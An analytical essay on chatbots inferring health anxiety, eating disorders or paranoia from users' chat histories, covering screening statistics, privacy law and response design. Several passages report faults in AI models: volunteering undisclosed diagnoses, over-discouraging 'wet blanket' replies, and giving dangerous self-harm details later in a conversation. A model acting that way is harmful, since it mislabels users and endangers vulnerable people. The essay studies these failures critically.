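The best way to tell Dana and Victor apart is probably to look for questions they repeat after getting an answer. Suppose a model reviews the sessions and counts only questions that the chatbot has already answered and to which the person adds nothing new. Dana's weekly counts might be 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6, and Victor's 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. With a baseline of zero and the same allowance and alarm, Dana's sums are again 0, 0, 2, 5 and 10, while Victor's stay at zero.

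I have made that separation artificially clean by choosing the numbers.

Real histories would be harder to interpret. Victor might repeat himself because treatment has affected his concentration, or because the first answer was confusing. The model would also have to recognize that "Could this still be cancer?" and "Do doctors ever miss stomach tumors?" are the same question from Dana, while "Is this pain normal?" may be a new question each time Victor asks it. Repetition shows only that answers aren't settling Dana's worry, not that her stomach is healthy.

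Lost sleep would help less in telling Dana and Victor apart. Fear may keep either of them awake, and Victor could also be in pain. If Dana writes that she hasn't slept properly for two weeks, that is a reason to take her distress seriously, whatever is causing it.

Abandoned activities are also ambiguous unless the person explains them. Victor and Dana might both stop going to choir practice, Victor because he is recovering from surgery and Dana because she can't bear to be away from her phone and its answers. Dana's reason would show that the asking itself has begun to damage her life. A model that recorded only "no longer goes to choir" would lose the reason, which is what distinguishes the two cases.

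For Gwen, the software would have to count the foods she has given up, minus any she has started eating again. She asks one question about food every week, so a sum based on the number of questions would stay at zero for all four months. Counting foods would also set off the alarm for Paul, who has celiac disease, in his first weeks, until his list of avoided foods stopped growing. For Walter, the software might track how often he responds to a reassuring result by suspecting another poison or another person.

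Any such rule also depends on which period sets the baseline. Colin asked about his mole 40 times in seven months, or about 1.3 times a week. If the software calculated his baseline from those months, it would treat that rate as normal and never raise an alarm. If it used a period before he noticed the mole, with no such questions, the sum would grow by about a third of a point a week and take roughly six months to pass 8. Someone who opens an account because she is already frightened has no record of a calmer period for comparison.

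## Screening accuracy and the harm of false alarms

The rule that flagged Dana, who was becoming obsessed with stomach cancer, also flagged Victor, who had bowel cancer. A company that ran a rule like this on every account would be screening its users. Doctors have learned to be careful about screening, because a test that works well in a clinic can do more harm than good when everyone takes it.

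### What justifies screening everyone

Before doctors screen a population, they want a test that finds most people with the condition and flags few people without it. They also want a treatment that works, preferably one that works better when started early. The benefit to the people the test finds has to exceed the harm to everyone else, including those it flags by mistake.

The best evidence on screening comes from trials that randomly assign people to screening or usual care, then compare their health later. When good trials are lacking, experts have to argue indirectly, by combining studies of the test's accuracy with studies of the treatment. This argument is weaker because people in treatment trials have usually sought treatment, while people found by screening may be less ill or may not want help.

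The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel of volunteer experts that decides which preventive services most American health plans must cover for free. It reached different conclusions about screening for eating disorders and screening for anxiety.

In *Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Adults* (2022), the USPSTF found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening people aged 10 or older who show no signs of an eating disorder. No study had directly tested the benefits or harms of screening. Seventeen studies had examined questionnaires. The most studied questionnaire, the SCOFF, had a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of 80 percent in adults.

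The panel also reviewed 40 treatment trials with 3,969 participants. Guided self-help clearly reduced the symptoms of binge eating disorder. But none of the trials enrolled people identified by screening in primary care, and none focused on anorexia. Many recruited through advertisements, which attract people who already know they have a problem.

The panel found insufficient evidence about routine screening but did not advise against it. It also told clinicians to watch for signs such as rapid weight loss and to listen to patients' concerns about eating. Such a finding is easy to misread. Contemporary Pediatrics described it in a headline as a statement "against" routine screening, and reported that eating disorder specialists were unhappy with it.

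The panel was more positive about screening for anxiety. USPSTF's *Anxiety Disorders in Adults* (2023) recommended screening adults aged 64 or younger and found insufficient evidence for older adults. But the direct evidence was no more encouraging than for eating disorders. Two randomized trials with 918 participants had tested screening, and neither found any difference in symptoms 13 to 22 weeks later.

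The recommendation therefore rests on the indirect argument. Short questionnaires detect generalized anxiety disorder fairly accurately, and psychological treatment reduced symptoms by about 0.4 standard deviations in ten trials of primary care patients with anxiety disorders. The effect was modest, but these patients were more like the people screening would find.

The two trials were too small to refute the argument, since only some of the 918 people had anything to find. They do show that an accurate test and an effective treatment may not produce a measurable benefit. Much depends on what happens after the test. The panel specified that anyone who tests positive needs a diagnostic assessment and then, if appropriate, treatment. A doctor's office can arrange both, but a chatbot can usually only suggest them.

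Neither statement covers orthorexia, health anxiety or paranoia, so they are useful mainly as precedents. Both still appear to be current, but the panel may not have reviewed the evidence recently. According to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026), the panel had not met for a year by September 2026, after a government shutdown and a postponement disrupted its meetings.

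### Why results from clinics don't transfer

In case-finding, clinicians look for a condition among people who have already come for help. This is easier to justify than screening, partly because the condition is more common among those people.

The PQ-16, the questionnaire for psychosis risk, had a positive predictive value of 44 percent among people seeking help, roughly one in ten of whom must have been at high risk. In a population where one in 100 people were at high risk, only about 6 percent of positive results would be correct, even if the questionnaire were as accurate there as in a clinic.

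People who come to a clinic also want help with a problem. They agree to answer questions about it and expect to hear the result, whereas Gwen only asked the chatbot for three dinners.

If Gwen wrote that eating bread frightened her, the assistant could respond without meeting the standard for a screening program, just as a doctor could. But the software can only detect her shrinking diet by examining everyone's history. That has to be justified, even if her diet is already a sign of illness and responding to it could be considered case-finding too.

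### The arithmetic for a million users

Suppose a company runs a detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent on a million users. These figures are generous. The best model that Sehgal and colleagues built to detect depression from chat histories had a sensitivity of 49 percent.

| | If 0.07 percent have the condition | If 5 percent have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 700 | 50,000 |
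| Correctly flagged | 630 | 45,000 |
| Missed | 70 | 5,000 |
| False alarms | About 9,990 | 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 6 percent | About 83 percent |

Both columns have nearly the same number of false alarms because most users in both are well. The columns differ in the number of real cases.

The lower rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate could change significantly. No newer figure seems to have replaced it. The estimate is based on signs in conversations rather than diagnoses, and it covers more than paranoia, so it only roughly indicates how rare a severe condition might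 be among users.

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges the problem shown in the table. It says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations, and compares this to testing for a rare disease.

The 0.07 percent may include false alarms. If OpenAI counted the users its system flagged, the true rate could be lower, or it could be higher if the system missed many people. Even if every flag was wrong, the system would have flagged only about 0.07 percent of well users in a week, which would put its specificity above 99.9 percent. That is much better than the detector in the table, but OpenAI's task was easier. One of its examples is a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and people write that for innocent reasons far less often than they ask for dinners without dairy.

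The detector in the table would need a specificity of about 99.94 percent for half its flags to be right at a base rate of 0.07 percent. Checking whether a detector had reached that level would be hard, because it would require knowing who was really ill, and experts disagree. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. They were rating replies rather than users, but there is little reason to expect much closer agreement about whether someone they have never met is becoming paranoid.

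The 5 percent column looks much better, and by Kikas and colleagues' estimate, health anxiety may be that common. But common conditions tend to overlap with ordinary behavior, which makes a specificity of 99 percent less likely. The GAD-7, a widely used anxiety questionnaire, has a pooled sensitivity of 79 percent and a specificity of 89 percent for generalized anxiety disorder. With those figures and a base rate of 5 percent, screening would produce 39,500 correct flags and 104,500 false alarms, so about 27 percent of flags would be correct.

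A company could make its detector stricter by raising the threshold for a flag. Suppose that at the 0.07 percent base rate, this raised the specificity to 99.9 percent but lowered the sensitivity to 60 percent. False alarms would fall from about 9,990 to about 1,000, and roughly 30 percent of flags would be correct, but the detector would miss 280 people instead of 70. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on what the company does with a flag.

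It could instead check each flag again. If a second test had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 567 of the 630 correct flags and only about 100 of the false alarms, so about 85 percent of the confirmed flags would be right. This is the best argument for having a model reread the original sessions, but a model that rereads the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes. If Paul never mentioned his celiac disease, rereading his sessions won't reveal it. New information is more likely to come from Paul himself.

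Staff could do little of this checking. The detector in the table would raise about three million false alarms among the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages in ChatGPT.

### A test that repeats every week

A doctor might screen someone for anxiety once and not again for years. The US Preventive Services Task Force found no evidence on how often screening should happen. Software could check every account weekly, which would give it 52 chances a year to be wrong about the same person.

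Suppose that the detector wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of healthy users each week, a tenth of the rate in the table. If its errors are independent from week to week, the share of healthy users it flags at least once in a year is:

1 − 0.999^52 ≈ 0.051

That is about 5 percent, or 51,000 people in every million. At the table's weekly rate of 1 percent, it would be 41 percent.

Real errors about the same person probably aren't independent, because the cause of an error one month is usually still there the next. Paul's celiac disease is permanent, Ruth's chemotherapy lasts for months, and a novelist writing about a poisoner may ask about poisons for a year. Memory can make this worse, because a mistaken note about someone may affect how the software interprets everything that person writes afterward.

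In the most extreme case, the detector would flag the same 1,000 people in every million each week and no one else. The total would still be 52,000 false alarms a year, but each of those people would get 52. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, with a fairly small group of users getting most of the false alarms.

If Paul explains his diagnosis once and the system remembers it, that correction could prevent dozens of false alarms. But the system would also keep missing the same people. Checking an account 52 times is hardly better than checking it once if the user never writes about what frightens her.

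### What a label can do to someone

Both USPSTF statements list labeling, stigma, and unnecessary referrals and treatment among the possible harms of a false positive. None of the eating disorder studies USPSTF reviewed directly measured the harms of screening. The two anxiety trials did not report harms either, though their results showed no pattern suggesting any. These harms are plausible, but nobody knows how common or severe they are.

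Clinics for people at high risk of psychosis give patients a frightening warning that usually doesn't come true. Some patients feel ashamed, worry about what their friends would think, or start watching their own thoughts for signs of madness. Others are relieved that their strange experiences have a name and that doctors have seen them before. The experiences can themselves cause shame, so withholding the label does not necessarily spare people that shame.

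The relief probably depends on the setting. A young man who goes to a clinic because he hears whispering at night wants an explanation. If a clinician talks to him for an hour, tells him that he is at risk and offers to see him again next week, he gets an explanation and an offer of further care. A user whom a chatbot flags by mistake has no such symptom to explain and gets no follow-up appointment. Even a correct flag may be unwelcome to Gwen, who isn't looking for an explanation and thinks her diet is going well.

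Chatbots already apply labels that users haven't given themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company's policy experts noticed that the model was more likely than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, to introduce a diagnosis the user had not disclosed, usually depression. They had seen the same tendency in two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The standing instructions that Anthropic adds to its own chatbot did less to curb it in Sonnet 5.

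Anthropic does not report how often the model volunteers diagnoses, so the behavior could be anywhere from occasional to common. A language model played the users in at least some of these tests. The tests concerned people in apparent distress, for whom depression may be a reasonable guess, but such a guess would be much less reasonable for someone asking about fish. Still, if a model volunteers diagnoses after a single worrying conversation, months of history would give it more material for them.

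In tests about disordered eating, the experts also found that Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely to offer unnecessary personal numbers, such as a body mass index or an estimate of calorie needs. It usually did so in a supportive context. This suggests that users who are correctly identified face risks too, since someone who already counts everything might do better without another number.

Users have objected to treatment much milder than a diagnosis. OpenAI began switching sensitive conversations to a different model in September 2025, and some subscribers complained online that harmless emotional messages had triggered the switch. These complaints show that people notice and resent being treated as a risk, but not how often it happens, because satisfied users had little reason to post. Anthropic tests for a related fault it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging,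 dismissive or moralizing. Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of them than Sonnet 4.6.

### Who gets the false alarms

People with chronic illnesses would probably get more than their share of false alarms, because they often ask about symptoms and anxiety often looks like physical illness. In research cited by the USPSTF, only 13.3 percent of primary care patients with generalized anxiety disorder named anxiety as their main concern, while 47.8 percent came with physical complaints and 34.7 percent with pain. Doctors rightly learn to consider anxiety when a patient complains of pain, but a detector that learned the same association would also flag many people whose pain has a physical cause.

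For these users, the worst consequence might be a change in later answers. Suppose the software saves a note that Ruth is anxious about her health. Two months later, she mentions that her calf is swollen and sore. People having chemotherapy are at higher risk of blood clots, so she should call her clinic that day. If the note leads the chatbot to tell her that worry can make ordinary aches feel alarming, she might wait. She would not know the note had affected the answer, so she could not correct it.

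Religious and cultural diets can also resemble a disorder. Meera, an invented user, is a Jain. Like many Jains, she eats no meat, eggs or root vegetables, which rules out potatoes, onions and garlic. During the four months of the rainy season, she also gives up leafy greens and stops eating after sunset. A rule that counts dropped foods could flag her every year. The consensus panel on orthorexia excluded restrictions that come from religion or culture, but the software can apply that exclusion only if she has given her reason, and she may not mention her religion when she asks for a recipe.

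Few of the studies the USPSTF reviewed tested eating disorder questionnaires in men, adolescents, or different racial and ethnic groups. In its anxiety statement, the panel noted that misdiagnosis of mental illness is more common among Black and Hispanic patients than among white patients in the US. A company that reported only its detector's overall accuracy could easily miss a much higher error rate in one of these groups.

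Some users would respond to a false alarm by telling the chatbot less. They might turn off its memory, move to another company's product or stop asking about anything embarrassing. Hearing about someone else's false alarm could be enough to make them do this. This could harm the 18 percent of American adults who use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about, since they may have nobody else to ask. It would also make the detector worse, because the people with the most to hide would be the first to stop sharing information.

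### What it costs to miss someone

Saying nothing also carries risk, because people with these conditions often go without help for a very long time. USPSTF cites research in which only 11 percent of US adults with an anxiety disorder started treatment within a year of onset, and the median delay was 23 years. People with eating disorders, especially anorexia, die at higher rates than the general population.

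If a company watched only users with a known history of mental illness to reduce false alarms, it would miss most of the people in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026). The study analyzed 185 reports of harm linked to chatbots, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Only 32.4 percent of the reports mentioned earlier mental illness, and 5.9 percent mentioned earlier psychosis. Some people may have left out earlier illness, and those who volunteer such reports aren't typical of chatbot users. But the finding fits the Vanderbilt records, in which most patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode.

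In 40.5 percent of the reports in the same study, the person had lost insight, meaning they no longer recognized that anything was wrong. This may be the best reason to look for people who haven't asked for help, since people who have lost insight are unlikely to come forward. Loss of sleep appeared in 15.7 percent of the reports and compulsive chatbot use in 13.0 percent, so a detector that relied on either sign would have missed most of these cases.

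A user's conversations can offer many chances to notice escalating behavior. Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them. These people had 4,761 conversations in total, an average of about 250 each, and the median conversation had only 14 messages. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not self-harm or psychological distress. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening.

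Some of the worst outcomes followed messages that a simple detector could have caught. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. His death is a strong argument for responding to explicit danger, but a much weaker one for flagging people like Gwen, whose messages are ambiguous and whose risk is less immediate. Morrin and colleagues also observe that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, and adjusting a detector would not help it find someone who writes nothing revealing.

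How a company should weigh the two kinds of error depends on the base rate and on what it does after a flag. At the lower base rate in the table, there are about 16 false alarms for every correct flag, so the help that one person gets has to outweigh the harm to 16 others. At the higher rate, there are nearly five correct flags for every false alarm. Slightly annoying 16 people with a brief question seems justified by a real chance of helping someone who is seriously ill, but telling 16 healthy people that they may be losing touch with reality is much harder to defend.

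Anorexia can be fatal, but a flag prevents a death only if it leads the person to effective treatment they would not otherwise have found. Nobody has measured how often a chatbot's flag would do that for any of the three patterns, and the two anxiety trials are a reason not to assume it would happen often.

A more accurate detector would not prevent every failure, because a model can recognize a danger and still respond badly. In some of Anthropic's tests, a user mentioned a distressing event, such as losing a job, and later asked an ordinary-looking question whose answer could help with a suicide attempt. Sonnet 5, which had become quicker to suggest a diagnosis, recognized the risk about as often as Sonnet 4.6 did, but it acted on that risk less consistently later in the conversation and more often gave the dangerous details. The instructions in Anthropic's own chatbot reduced the problem.

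## Privacy and consent

Even with a perfectly accurate detector, a company would be drawing conclusions about people who had only asked for help with dinner. Whether it may do so depends on exactly how it uses their messages, because permission for one use doesn't cover another.

### From a loose ring to an eating disorder

Nadia, an invented user, asks a chatbot about four small things over three months:

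- whether a jeweler can make her ring smaller
- which thermal tops are thin enough to wear under office clothes
- how to tell a friend that she will come to the wedding but leave before the meal
- whether she can get a refund on a restaurant voucher

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot, in separate conversations, that her ring is loose, her office is cold and she wants to leave a dinner early. She never mentions her health, and she would tell a stranger any of these things. Together they suggest that she is losing weight, feeling cold and avoiding meals with other people, so software might infer that she has an eating disorder. But the ring may have been her grandmother's, the office may be badly heated, and she may have a train to catch. The inference would leave the company with either a false belief about her health or knowledge of something she may not have admitted to anyone.

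The company could do four things with Nadia's messages, and each needs its own justification.

1. Remember what she said. The chatbot keeps a note that her ring is too big. This saves her from repeating herself, and it won't surprise her, since she mentioned it.
2. Infer a condition. Software concludes that she may have an eating disorder. She didn't ask for this, so the justification has to be that the conclusion is probably right and likely to help her.
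3. Store the inference. A conclusion that the software discards can affect only one reply. A stored one can affect replies for months, and other people may find it.
4. Tell someone else. Once an employee or a relative knows, Nadia can't undo it by deleting her account.

The inference reduces Nadia's privacy even though the company already had all four messages. A person would need hours to find them among her other chats, and might never connect them. Anyone can read the words "possible eating disorder" in a second, or search for them across millions of accounts.

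### European law

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits companies from processing certain kinds of personal data, including health data, unless an exception applies.

In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this protection extends to facts that someone could only deduce. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that made heads of publicly funded bodies declare their private interests, most of which an ethics commission published online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so readers could work out a person's sexual orientation, and the court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data. It also rejected a narrower reading for health data, and noted that combining pieces of information can build up a "particularly detailed picture" of someone's private life.

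*CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the law firm Matheson's summary of the ruling, explains that anyone processing such data needs a legal basis under Article 9 as well as under Article 6, which covers all personal data.

A detector for eating disorders would almost certainly fall under Article 9 because its purpose is to produce information about health. Explicit consent is the exception that fits best. Another exception lets a company protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and Nadia is able to consent.

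It is less clear whether her message about the ring is health data before anyone draws a conclusion from it. On the broadest reading of the ruling, almost any long chat history would count as health data, because software could infer something about the user's health from it. Even an ordinary chatbot memory feature would then be hard to run without explicit consent.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft from the EU's member governments appeared to drop several of the most far-reaching changes, including a new definition of personal data, according to *Assessment of the first draft*, a March 2026 analysis by the digital rights group EDRi.

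The EU AI Act's restrictions on emotion recognition don't cover a detector that infers health anxiety or paranoia from the wording of typed messages. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from people's biometric data, as the European Commission (2026) confirms in its July guidelines. Biometric data come from the body or the way someone moves or speaks.

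The Act also bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* report that, according to the Commission, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text.

Voice chats could be different, because software that judged Colin's fear about his mole from a tremor in his voice would probably meet the definition of an emotion recognition system. It would then count as high-risk, and its operator would have to tell him about it. The European Union's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition. These limits don't exempt a text-based detector from the GDPR.

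### Two laws in Washington

Washington State has one law that restricts health inferences and another that will soon require some detection.

The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) protects health information that the federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, doesn't cover. HIPAA applies only to certain organizations, such as most health care providers, though many people assume it protects anything they reveal about their health.

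The Washington act defines collecting data to include inferring it, and its definition of health data includes conclusions that an algorithm derives from "nonhealth information". Nadia's ring is an example of such information. A company may collect health data only with opt-in consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Finding Nadia a jeweler doesn't require inferring whether she has an eating disorder, so the company would probably need her consent to make that inference.

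The act has exceptions for preventing fraud, security incidents and illegal activity, but no general exception for protecting a user's own health. To tell a third party about Nadia, the company would normally need her separate consent. She could also ask to see the data it held about her and have it deleted, though the company could take up to six months to clear it from its backups.

The second law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have "reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders". A companion chatbot gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that a definition like this may also cover general-purpose assistants.

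A company might argue that the new law makes detection necessary to its service, because it can't legally offer the chatbot without detection. This is a good argument when it covers only what users express. If someone writes that she makes herself vomit after meals, software can identify that from the message. Nadia has expressed nothing like that. The new law doesn't mention the older one, so it is unclear how far the duty to identify eating disorders would excuse inferring one without consent.

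Gluck also raises the problem of distinguishing harmful language from harmless talk about health. Orthorexia fits the law especially badly because the law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, while Gwen, whose diet shrank to a few foods, believes she is looking after herself. The law also requires a referral to crisis resources such as a suicide hotline, which would probably baffle her.

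### Chatbot and therapy laws in other states

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the chatbot laws that 12 states had passed by September 2026. All 12 require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to help. Several also require this for other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, violence or eating disorders. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska reach well beyond companion apps, covering publicly available services that mainly simulate human conversation (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*).

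A company could meet most of these duties by examining one conversation at a time. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the chatbot must offer "additional intervention" to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. If the person returns in a new session, the chatbot would need some kind of memory to account for the earlier referral. The law, as Gluck describes it, doesn't define the additional intervention.

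Oregon defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal conversation. An assistant that remembered Gwen's meals and asked how she felt about eating would do all three. It might still fall outside the definition if its makers hadn't designed it to simulate a relationship, but a check-in feature would make it harder to argue that they hadn't.

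California and Oregon also require annual reports on how many crisis referrals a chatbot has made. These reports let the public see how often detection leads to a referral, but they can't include information that identifies users.

New York added a law for children in October 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it prohibits a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18. Companies must check users' ages and then delete the age data, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). Companies could likewise make inferences about a user's health without keeping them.

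The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and forbids them to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Because the ban on detection applies to those professionals, an Illinois therapist couldn't use software to spot Colin's anxiety, while a chatbot company that offers no therapy might be free to do so. But the act defines therapy to include services that diagnose a mental health problem, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. A chatbot that told Colin he had illness anxiety disorder would therefore be harder to defend legally than one that asked whether its answers were helping.

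Colorado has prohibited AI therapy chatbots since August 2026, and a companion law also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as dietitians, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them (Quartz, 2026).

### Default or opt-in

The people who most need detection may be the least likely to ask for it because, like Gwen, they may not recognize that anything is wrong. An opt-in system would mostly enroll people who already suspect they have a problem and could look for help themselves. This is a serious argument for running detection on everyone unless they turn it off.

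The best objection to monitoring people for their own good is that nobody has demonstrated a benefit. If detection reliably led people to treatment that worked, that might excuse the lack of permission. But the two trials of anxiety screening found no improvement, and most people flagged for a rare condition would not have it. The company would have examined and misjudged their messages without asking them. The same argument could also justify monitoring people for almost anything.

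One argument for making monitoring opt-in is confidentiality. People who learned that software was assessing their mental health might stop asking about their drinking or their weight, and they would lose both the useful answers and the monitoring. Another argument is autonomy, because an adult is entitled to eat a strange diet or worry a lot without justifying it to a company.

A defender of default detection can answer that Gwen can't make a free choice about a pattern she hasn't noticed. Showing it only to her would give her more information and leave the decision with her. The company could test whether detection makes people less willing to disclose by explaining it clearly to a random group of users and seeing whether they asked fewer health questions than the rest. Some might ask more, if they thought the chatbot would alert them when something was wrong.

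On balance, there is a good case for letting a chatbot respond by default to what someone writes in the current session, since it has to read the message anyway. The case for telling other people by default is weak outside an emergency. Opt-in is the better rule for inferring a condition from months of sessions, at least until there is evidence that the inference helps. The GDPR and the Washington health data act both support this approach.

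OpenAI's safety summaries work even when a user has turned memory off. Because OpenAI confined them to acute dangers, this default is much easier to defend than it would be if they also covered diets.

Under an opt-in rule, the company could ask every user when they first turn on memory, so that nobody has to find a setting, "If your questions about food or health start to look like a problem, should I mention it?" Gwen might well have said yes in week 1, when she had given up only white bread, but by week 10 she would have had more reason to refuse. Asking at that point wouldn't help people who were already ill when they opened their accounts, and some users would click yes without reading. The question would also need to explain what the software would read and keep, and how to withdraw consent.

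### What each design protects and misses

In the Lithuanian case, the EU court asked whether a less intrusive measure could have worked just as well. The same question is useful for a chatbot, because designs with stronger privacy protections tend to miss more of the obsessive behavior.

| Design | What it protects | What it fails to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Check the current session only | No inference outlasts the conversation | Any change across sessions, including Gwen's |
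| Notes that expire | Old mistakes and old secrets disappear | Changes slower than the expiry period |
| Notes the user can read and correct | Users can remove errors and add missing reasons | Problems a user deletes because she doesn't accept them |
| Advance instructions | The user chooses the subject and the response | Problems the user doesn't expect |
| Alerts to a chosen contact | The user chooses who finds out | Nothing extra, but people may hide things or name nobody |

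A note that expired after 30 days would cover only four or five of Gwen's 17 weekly questions. One compromise is to keep dated facts longer than conclusions. The software could store "stopped eating dairy, week 7" for six months but delete "possible eating disorder" after 30 days. To reach that conclusion again, it would have to go back to the evidence, which by then might include a doctor's diagnosis or a return to eating dairy.

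If users could correct the chatbot's notes about them, Paul could add his celiac disease, but the notes would need careful wording. Nadia shouldn't learn from a settings page that the chatbot has flagged her for a possible eating disorder. Any such note could alarm someone who is becoming paranoid. Walter, who suspects his sister is poisoning him, might take a file about his suspicions as proof that the chatbot was helping her. Hiding the file would be worse, because if he found it later, he would be right that someone had been keeping secret notes on him.

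Users can avoid many of these privacy and consent problems by giving instructions in advance. A man whose panic attacks feel like heart attacks could write, on a calm day, "Tell me if I keep asking about my heart." He would then have chosen the purpose of the counting and limited it to one subject. Under the Washington act, the counting would also be part of a service he requested. WellnessBot, the eating disorder chatbot, similarly used warning signs that participants had listed themselves.

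If a user asks a chatbot to tell him when he keeps asking about his health, the chatbot should ask what he means by "keep asking," since that could be three questions in a day or ten in a month. It should also ask what he wants the reminder to say, because he may accept a sentence he wrote himself more easily than a warning from a company. The instruction shouldn't apply to new symptoms. If he reports chest pain unlike anything he has had before, he needs medical advice, and a reminder about his habit could be dangerous.

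He may also change his mind late one night, when he is frightened, and tell the chatbot to forget the instruction and just answer. It is hard to say which wish should count. If the chatbot obeys at once, the instruction fails exactly when he needs it, but if it refuses, he loses control of his own settings. He could decide this in advance too, for instance by having cancellations take effect the next morning. But he should be able to immediately cancel any instruction that involves telling other people, because he can't take back what they learn.

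Alerts to a contact depend on some other system to detect the problem first. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name someone to be notified when they might need support. Naming a contact isn't the same as agreeing to every possible alert. Nadia might want her sister to know if she were suicidal but not if she had skipped lunch, so she should be able to choose which subjects trigger an alert as well as who receives it.

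### Other people with access

All these designs depend on each account having only one user. Suppose a couple and their teenage daughter share one. The father asks about statins, the mother about hot flushes, and the daughter about how to skip dinner without anyone noticing. Software could combine their questions into one very worrying health record, or raise the daughter's question the next time her father opened the app. Separate profiles would help if the family used them. When there are signs that several people are using an account, the software should rely only on the current session.

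An abusive partner is a more dangerous reader of these notes. Joanne's partner has already put a tracking app on her phone. If he opens her chatbot and finds the page where she can correct its notes, he might learn that she has photographed a bruise and is afraid of being drugged. Her chats contain the same information, but she may have deleted them. Deleting a session should therefore also delete every note drawn from it. The company could also require a password to view the notes, though someone who controls her phone may know it.

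Joanne's partner may also be her emergency contact, because she named him years ago or because he made her. An alert that she seemed frightened would then go to the person she was frightened of. She needs to be able to remove him without the system notifying him, and the chatbot shouldn't treat a choice she made under pressure as consent.

The risk of a data breach is a reason not to store conclusions about users at all. In the earlier example of a million users and a rare condition, a thief who copied the list of flagged accounts would have the names of nearly 10,000 people wrongly marked as possibly psychotic, and employers or relatives who saw the list couldn't tell which marks were wrong. Deleting each flag after 30 days would limit the damage. If flags arose evenly through the year, a single theft would then expose about a twelfth of the year's total.

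Courts can demand records too. OpenAI acknowledges that the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health involve private information that needs sensitive handling in court. In a custody dispute, Joanne's partner might try to obtain her chat history. A stored note reading "possible paranoia" could do her more harm than any message she wrote, because it would look like an expert's finding even though software wrote it. The Illinois therapy law makes communications with licensed professionals confidential, but not conversations with a general chatbot. Expiry dates offer only partial protection, since a court can order a company to preserve records it would otherwise delete.

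## What the assistant should say and do

Suppose Dana, whose fear of stomach cancer set off the alarm in week five, had agreed when she turned on memory to let the chatbot mention a pattern in her health questions. That permission doesn't settle what the chatbot should say. It could answer her next question without mentioning the pattern, or it could tell her to see a psychiatrist, which would do much more harm if the alarm was wrong.

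### A graded response

The assistant can limit the harm from its mistakes by starting with small steps and requiring more evidence for larger ones.

| What the assistant does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Answers the present question on its merits | The question itself |
| Refers to an earlier answer instead of reassuring the user again | The same question, with no new facts |
| Asks about time spent, sleep, eating and daily life | Several repeats, or one remark that suggests harm |
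| Describes the pattern without a diagnosis | Dated messages that the user could check |
| Invites correction | None, since this belongs with any description of a pattern |
| Suggests a clinician or a trusted person | The user's own account of distress or harm, or a symptom that needs examining |
| Urges immediate help | One credible sign of danger |

The assistant should recommend urgent help on less evidence than the table's placement of urgent help suggests, because delay can be fatal. Someone who reports crushing chest pain or a plan to kill herself needs help now, even if this is her first message. The assistant should therefore check for danger first.

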